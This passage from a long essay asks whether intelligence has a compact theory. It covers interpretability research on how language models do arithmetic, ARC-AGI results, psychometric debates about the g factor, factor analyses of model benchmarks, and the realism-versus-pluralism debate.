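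This description has nine terms, one for the line and a cosine and sine for each circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with the activity the description predicts, they got about 86% of the effect of putting in the real activity. Middle layers seem to combine the positions of the two numbers into the positions of their sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. However, the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the positions. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but the evidence for a clock is weaker in large models.

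Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism. But a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could get its information from the circle that repeats every 10, and one that responds to even numbers could use the circle that repeats every 2. So the heuristics may partly describe in single neurons what the circles describe in their combined activity. The circles give the shorter description, but it is incomplete. The researchers' formulas for individual neurons preserved only about 75% of the real neurons' performance, and a general statistical summary of the model's activity did better than the circles on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

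Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found two parallel pathways for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Only one in any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough to settle on 95. An online review of the paper compares the last-digit features to memorised multiplication tables. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

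The same study also found a more recognisable chain of reasoning. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model internally represented Texas and used that representation to answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. Alongside this two-step inference, the model also used a shortcut, a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

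Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, in which simple evolutionary principles produce intricate organisms. They got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. Methods like theirs are more likely to reveal the parts of a network that have a simple description, so the unexplained parts could be messier.

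### Symbols, words and code

A general rule for addition should apply equally to "5 + 3", a story about apples and a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in three Llama 3 models (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). They listed the most important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and code, then looked for neurons on all three lists. In the 8-billion-weight model, these shared neurons were enough to preserve nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers still worked.

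Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures occur because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, rather than because each format has its own circuit.

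That conclusion seems a little too strong. The copied activations came from the second half of the network, and researchers can read the answer from the model's activity by about layer 19 of 32, so the copying may have transferred the answer. This would show that the formats share a way of representing answers, but not that the model calculates them in the same way. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, although partial overlap was common. The models' arithmetic therefore depends less on wording than memorised sums would, but it still isn't one rule applied to every case.

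### What makes a network learn a rule

In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its roughly 3,800 examples and did badly on other pairs of numbers. By about pass 9,400 it had learned the clock rule, though it still relied partly on the memorised answers. These then faded, and accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking", and here it came at the end of a long, gradual change.

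The network learned the rule only when trained with weight decay or some similar pressure. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which favours solutions that work with small weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each memorised example adds 1 unit of weight and the clock takes 2,000 units regardless of the number of examples, memorising needs less weight than the clock for 1,000 examples but more for 3,800. Favouring small weights resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

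*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on questions that require several steps, such as who employs Anna's mother. Networks learned to combine facts sooner when the training data contained more conclusions drawn from each basic fact. Ordinary text often contains too few such conclusions, though researchers can add artificial examples. Small initial weights and strong weight decay also favoured rules over memorised answers.

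Without such conditions, models often learn shortcuts. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, performance on multi-step questions fell to little more than a third when researchers removed questions a model could answer by direct association. In another, models did well on arithmetic problems with a fixed layout, but their performance collapsed when the order of the statements changed.

The way a model receives numbers affects which rules it can learn. The column method taught in schools works digit by digit, but the models in Nikankin and colleagues' study receive a number such as "226" as a single unit. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied these circuits into a larger network and trained it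 mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction.

Language models may rely on heuristics for arithmetic because sums make up a tiny part of their training text, and most are short. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it separately from the other possible causes. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training and found that its heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign of a jump to a general rule.

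Transformers can therefore learn either a short rule or a large set of heuristics, depending on the task, the data and the training. A single example, whether messy or as tidy as modular addition, doesn't show what all learned content is like.

### A shared workspace

Multi-step reasoning requires a way to make an intermediate result, such as Texas, available to later steps. According to a theory in neuroscience, the brain does this with a global workspace. Most of the brain's processes work separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters the workspace, where many of them can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example: people do not notice the circuits that adjust their posture, but they can describe and control a plan for where to shop.

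Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Anthropic's models. They calculated how a small change to the activity in a layer would affect the words the model might produce at that point or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. If a pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to say "halfway", they treat it as the model's representation of "halfway". At any moment, only a small number of these patterns are strongly active.

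In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the request or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of patterns in a model, it could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

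Their method identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many that need several. The models also lack the feedback loops that are central to the theory about the brain. Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop that theory, and Lionel Naccache discussed the work with an Anthropic researcher before it was published. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions.

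If the finding holds up in other developers' models, it will be a short, testable general statement about how learned content is organised. It would help explain how a system made largely of heuristics can also reason in steps. But it doesn't specify which concepts a model will have or how the model will use them.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

A theory of what one network has learned would be much more useful if other networks learned the same things. Studies of modular addition provide some evidence that they do. Nanda and colleagues found the clock in networks with different numbers of layers and different prime moduli. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

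But networks can also solve this problem in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts how researchers discovered an alternative to the clock algorithm, which they named the "pizza" algorithm, and notes that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel. The pizza algorithm finds the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock, this point is at 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock again. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction, so the network has to use hands that turn at other speeds. Both algorithms place numbers on circles, so two networks can represent numbers in the same way and still compute with them differently.

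In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their representations converge because they all reflect the same world. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest was only about 16%. This is far above the 1% expected by chance, but most of the items on the two lists still differed. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

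Even full convergence would not produce a compact theory by itself. If every network learned the same million concepts, researchers would need to describe them only once, but the description would still be long.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

The sums and facts in these studies resemble what the models saw in training. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued that language models are limited to such cases. In his account, a model stores a huge number of small programs during training, then retrieves and runs the one that best fits a prompt. If none fits, it cannot assemble a new one in response. Chollet considers intelligence to be the ability to assemble new programs, not skill at familiar tasks. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found look a lot like his stored programs.

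In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles to test this ability, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every enclosed area", and apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76%, and 87% with much more computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

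ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has published these scores for leading models:

| Test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
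| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% using a different harness, which includes OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

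These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on language models cannot adapt to novelty. They fit better with the narrower claim that a model cannot adapt to novelty if it has to answer immediately.

### What reasoning and search add

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces the next word. It can take as many steps as the problem requires by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which writing down intermediate results helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and made little difference or lowered performance elsewhere.

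Search helps with grid puzzles because the solver can check each guess. A proposed rule has to reproduce all the example pairs, and most wrong rules fail. If a model finds the right rule in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the examples expose every wrong rule, it has about a 51% chance of finding the right rule within 14 attempts and over a 99% chance within 100. In late 2025 the company Poetiq built a program that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and revise solutions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the price per puzzle from about 80 cents to about $30.

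Here, as in mathematics, recognition suggests what to try and an explicit check rejects most of the mistakes, so a stock of heuristics can work well beyond the cases it was learned from. The procedure for combining the heuristics is also short, though the heuristics themselves may take much longer to describe.

### Why a score does not reveal the method

The scores don't show how the models solve the puzzles. Developers can generate and train on millions of similar ones, so a puzzle that is new to a model may still contain familiar parts. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 referred to the right colours in its reasoning, although the test gave it only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently learned the puzzles' colour code in training. It may not have seen the answers, but the puzzles were less novel to it than their designers intended.

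Two systems can also get similar scores in different ways. In 2024 Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on the same ARC-style problems. Some learned to write a program that carries out each puzzle's rule, while others learned to produce the final grid directly. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual concepts. Combining the two methods solved more puzzles than either alone.

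A more direct test is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with simpler grid puzzles, each built around a basic concept such as "inside" or "on top of". When the models received the grids as text, the best ones were about as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied on superficial features of the examples more often than people's did. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, as with the model whose explanation of its addition described carrying the one, so researchers would also have to trace the model's circuits to find out which rule it used. No published account of how a leading model solves these puzzles is as detailed as the account of modular addition.

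## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

The third premise of the argument from informal reasoning extends the argument's claims about people to all minds, on the assumption that "intelligence in general" is one thing and human intelligence is a fair sample of it. Some opponents of the argument also assume that intelligence is one thing. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, for example, puts every possible agent on a single scale. But psychologists have disagreed for over a century about whether even human intelligence is a single ability.

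### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on all of them.

Researchers now have several statistical methods for finding such a factor. In one of the simplest, principal component analysis, they put all the tests on the same scale and find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between people. Then they calculate how much of the total variation in scores this sum accounts for. If there are K tests and every pair has a correlation of r, the share is

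(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in standardized scores on ten uncorrelated tests, and 55% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the typical figure for human tests at 40–60%.

The factor predicts how well people do at school and work, and even their health. When different psychologists build separate sets of tests, the factors they find correlate at more than 0.95. But Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical summary, and there is little doubt that it exists. Psychological g would be a single capacity in the mind that causes the correlations, such as the speed or efficiency of a person's nerve cells. The existence of psychometric g does not establish that there is such a capacity.

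### Thomson's pool of small abilities

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that correlations like Spearman's could arise by chance from many separate abilities. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) traces the argument from dice experiments in 1916 to a mature version in which each test samples from a large pool of "bonds" in the mind.

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 small abilities, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at any other. Each test draws on a random half of the pool, and a person's score is the sum of those 500 abilities. Two tests will have about 250 abilities in common. If each ability has a variance of 1, then:

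- the variance of each test's scores is 500
- the covariance of the two tests is 250, because only the shared abilities contribute to it
- the correlation is 250/500 = 0.5

A general factor would account for 55% of the variation in ten such tests, well within the range found in people, although the model contains no general ability.

The tests can draw on shares of the pool other than half. If one test draws on a share p and another on a share q, their correlation is √p × √q. In Spearman's theory, the correlation between two tests is also a product of two numbers, each measuring how strongly one of the tests depends on g. The two theories therefore predict the same pattern of correlations, as *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of research notes, points out.

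Thomson's model can even explain why separate sets of tests agree so well. If each set has 20 tests that each draw on half of the pool, people's totals on the two sets will correlate at about 0.95, because each total roughly measures a person's ability across the whole pool. A total would also predict success at work if jobs draw on the same pool.

Spearman thought Thomson's argument was contrived. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who revived it, simulated 11 tests that drew on 500 shared abilities and 500 unique ones. One factor accounted for about 30% of the variation, according to jordantgh's *G Factor Thoughts*. Shalizi did not offer thousands of independent abilities as a serious account of how people think. *g a statistical myth*, a LessWrong post, quotes him saying so and argues that his case would be stronger with a credible alternative to g. He would need one to explain human thought,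 but he was only showing that the correlations can exist without a common cause, and an unrealistic model is enough for that.

A more realistic alternative is mutualism, proposed by Han van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, in which abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For instance, reading well helps a child learn new words, and knowing more words helps her read. Suppose two abilities would reach uncorrelated levels a and b on their own, but each also gains a fraction c of the other's level. They then end up at x = a + cy and y = b + cx. If a and b vary equally across children, x and y will correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). When c is only 1/4, the correlation is 0.47, again without a general ability.

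A single mechanism could still lie behind g, but the correlations are also compatible with tests drawing on overlapping sets of mental processes, or with abilities strengthening one another. The correlations also reflect only differences between people. If everyone learned by the same procedure and differed only in experience, that procedure would contribute nothing to the variation in test scores, however important it was. The size of g is therefore poor evidence for or against a compact theory of human learning.

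### General factors in language models

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied a similar analysis to 591 language models and 12 benchmarks, as Krakauer recounts. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They called it achievement rather than intelligence because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether this factor changes over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science questions.

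The first factor accounted for 90% of the variation among these 19 models, partly because later models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive. Models that were unusually good for their date on one test therefore tended to be unusually good on the others.

He then analysed each period separately, leaving out the science questions because fewer models had taken them:

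| Period | Models | Share of variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that models improved evenly while every developer took the same approach of using larger networks and more data. The models became less alike once developers began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

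The last row can't support this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, so that only chance correlations remained, the first factor still accounted for at least 64% in one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, chance should produce a figure that high more often. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test, and he found no statistically reliable second factor in any period he could test.

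The evidence for the earlier fall is stronger. With the science questions included, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second period and the third. This may not reflect specialisation, because the share would also fall if models became more equal in overall ability. If each score has a general part and a part specific to the test, and the general part has three times the standard deviation of the specific part, then any two tests correlate at 0.9, which gives a share of 92% for five tests. If the spread of the general part halves and nothing else changes, the share falls to 75%. The average score in Krakauer's data rose from 59% to 80% between these periods, so models near the top had less room to differ.

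Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain one kind of skill at the expense of another. However, removing the factor produces negative correlations even without such trade-offs. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark means lower remainders on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

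Epoch AI's Capabilities Index summarises each model's ability as a single number. The method assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and it chooses the values that best fit the published scores. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests and measure the pace of progress. But the method would assign every model a number whether its scores came from one mechanism or many, so the index can't show which is true.

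A single number also doesn't show which tasks a system passes and which it fails. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They also compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the top models on one were often not the top models on the other. The strength of a general factor therefore depends on which tests researchers include, and Krakauer's core benchmarks all resemble written exams.

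### Realism and pluralism

The statistics leave open whether there is one kind of intelligence to have a theory of. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two opposing views of this question, with a range of positions in between:

| | Intelligence realism | Intelligence pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal computational process, which different systems carry out more or less well | Several processes with no common measure |
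| How to study it | Look for the universal process | Study each process in the environment where it developed |
| Comparing systems | Rank them by how closely they approximate the universal process | Such rankings are impossible or meaningless |

This realism is stronger than the "realism about rationality" that Ngo described, because it also includes the claim that researchers can rank actual systems. A compact theory doesn't require a ranking. For example, the theory of natural selection covers both beetles and oak trees but doesn't imply that either is better evolved.

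Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate pluralism with desert ants, which search for food on nearly featureless ground. An ant tracks the distance and direction of each part of its walk and combines these into a direct route home. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. This method works well in a desert but would work badly in a forest, where obstacles are common and landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that either there is no best method of navigation or the best method depends on the environment, and they think either option undermines realism.

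A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and differ only in how they solve it. Pluralists respond that "route planning" is a description that human observers impose on ants, which merely follow chemical gradients that happened to help their ancestors survive. On their view, ants and people have different problems, because a problem exists only for a particular kind of agent in a particular environment.

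The chemical gradients are an odd choice, since the example was meant to show that desert ants find their way by combining distances and directions. A 2006 experiment by Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues makes the realist description look quite natural. They let ants walk 10 metres to some food and then glued stilts to their legs. On the way back, the ants went about 15 metres before they began searching for the nest. The ants seem to have kept some record of the distance in steps, which the stilts had lengthened. The same arithmetic describes the ants' route and how a ship's navigator estimates her position without landmarks, so the problem they share is not just a human invention.

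The first part of the pluralists' case also seems weak. Russell and Subramanian's definition of the best program for a limited machine includes the environment as an input, so under the same short definition one method can be best in a desert and another in a forest. Pluralists answer that this assumes people can compare environments and costs well enough to say what is best. That is a serious problem for a ranking of all minds, because someone would have to decide how much navigation matters relative to, say, social skill, but it is much less of a problem for a theory of one task, such as getting home.

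Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a problem. If intelligence is whatever enables a creature to cope with its own environment, then every surviving species has it, and calling a species intelligent does not distinguish it from any other. They suggest that researchers with this view may do better to study other properties, such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to others.

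If pluralists are right, the third premise of the argument from informal reasoning is false, because there is no intelligence in general for human reasoning to represent. The argument's conclusion would still be true in a sense, since there can be no theory of something that doesn't exist, but the messiness of human thought would not be the reason. Pluralists also accept that mathematics can describe each kind of intelligent behaviour and deny only that one framework unites them all. Their view therefore allows for a compact theory of each ability.

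### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun said on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him from the same podcast as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. He said, for example, that people are bad at chess compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

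Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains are approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. People play chess imperfectly, but he thought it more telling that they had invented chess and aeroplanes with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

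LeCun and three co-authors developed his side a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people call human intelligence general because they define generality by what humans can do. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, seems good at chess only compared with other people. They reply to Hassabis that people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems" because their time, memory and attention are limited, whatever they could do with unlimited resources.

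This answer is right about Turing machines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take over 30 years. An ordinary processor completes them in about a second. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, so this kind of generality can't distinguish people from laptops.

But the tiny sliver is not much of an argument either, because nearly all possible problems are patternless, as with the no-free-lunch theorems. It is more useful to ask how well people do on problems with some structure, and here Hassabis's point about aeroplanes has force. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. It is hard to see how designing an airliner belongs in that range, unless we stretch it to include whatever people turn out to be able to do.

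Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, explains why such arguments go in circles. He defines a system's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from some specified mixture, with specified limits on time, memory and other resources. Without the mixture and the limits, the claim that a system is general has no definite meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person scores 0.9 on everyday tasks and 0.1 on long calculations, while a calculator scores 0 and 1:

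| Mixture of tasks | Person's average | Calculator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% everyday, 10% calculation | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 20% everyday, 80% calculation | 0.26 | 0.80 |

LeCun and Hassabis agree about most of the facts. LeCun is thinking of a mix of tasks, including some at which computers or bats excel, while Hassabis is thinking of what people could learn with far fewer limits.

The specified resources should include tools. Krakauer compares testing a language model without its usual tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games with two different harnesses show how much this can matter. Dhar and colleagues also define generality as average performance over a mixture of tasks, and stress that measuring it does not require a hidden quality called intelligence. For a stated mixture, someone can therefore say that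 people are more general than calculators without deciding between realism and pluralism.

### From human minds to other minds

Whether a fact about human reasoning applies to other minds depends on why it is true of people. People use heuristics partly because they have limited time. Ants and chess programs also have limited time, so we should expect them to use heuristics too. But this prediction comes from a short principle about limited reasoners, so anyone who uses it to defend the third premise concedes that part of informal reasoning has a compact theory, which contradicts the second premise.

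Other facts about human reasoning depend on human bodies, history and culture. People consider a car seat a kind of chair partly because they have bodies that sit. Language models picked up many such judgements from human writing, and early ones also showed belief bias. A system that learned from something other than human writing might not make these judgements or show this bias.

Even if human reasoning has no compact theory, that is weak evidence that the same is true of every possible mind. Brains and language models are the only two cases of broad intelligence that researchers have studied closely, and they are not independent, because the models learned from what people wrote. An octopus would be a better test, because its last common ancestor with humans lived over 500 million years ago and many of its neurons are in its arms, which can act partly on their own. However, researchers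 know far less about how octopuses solve problems than about how people do.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim about learned content. Everyday facts like those Cyc's staff wrote down come from the world rather than from human psychology, so any mind that knows them, however it reasons, will probably contain a lot that has no compact theory.
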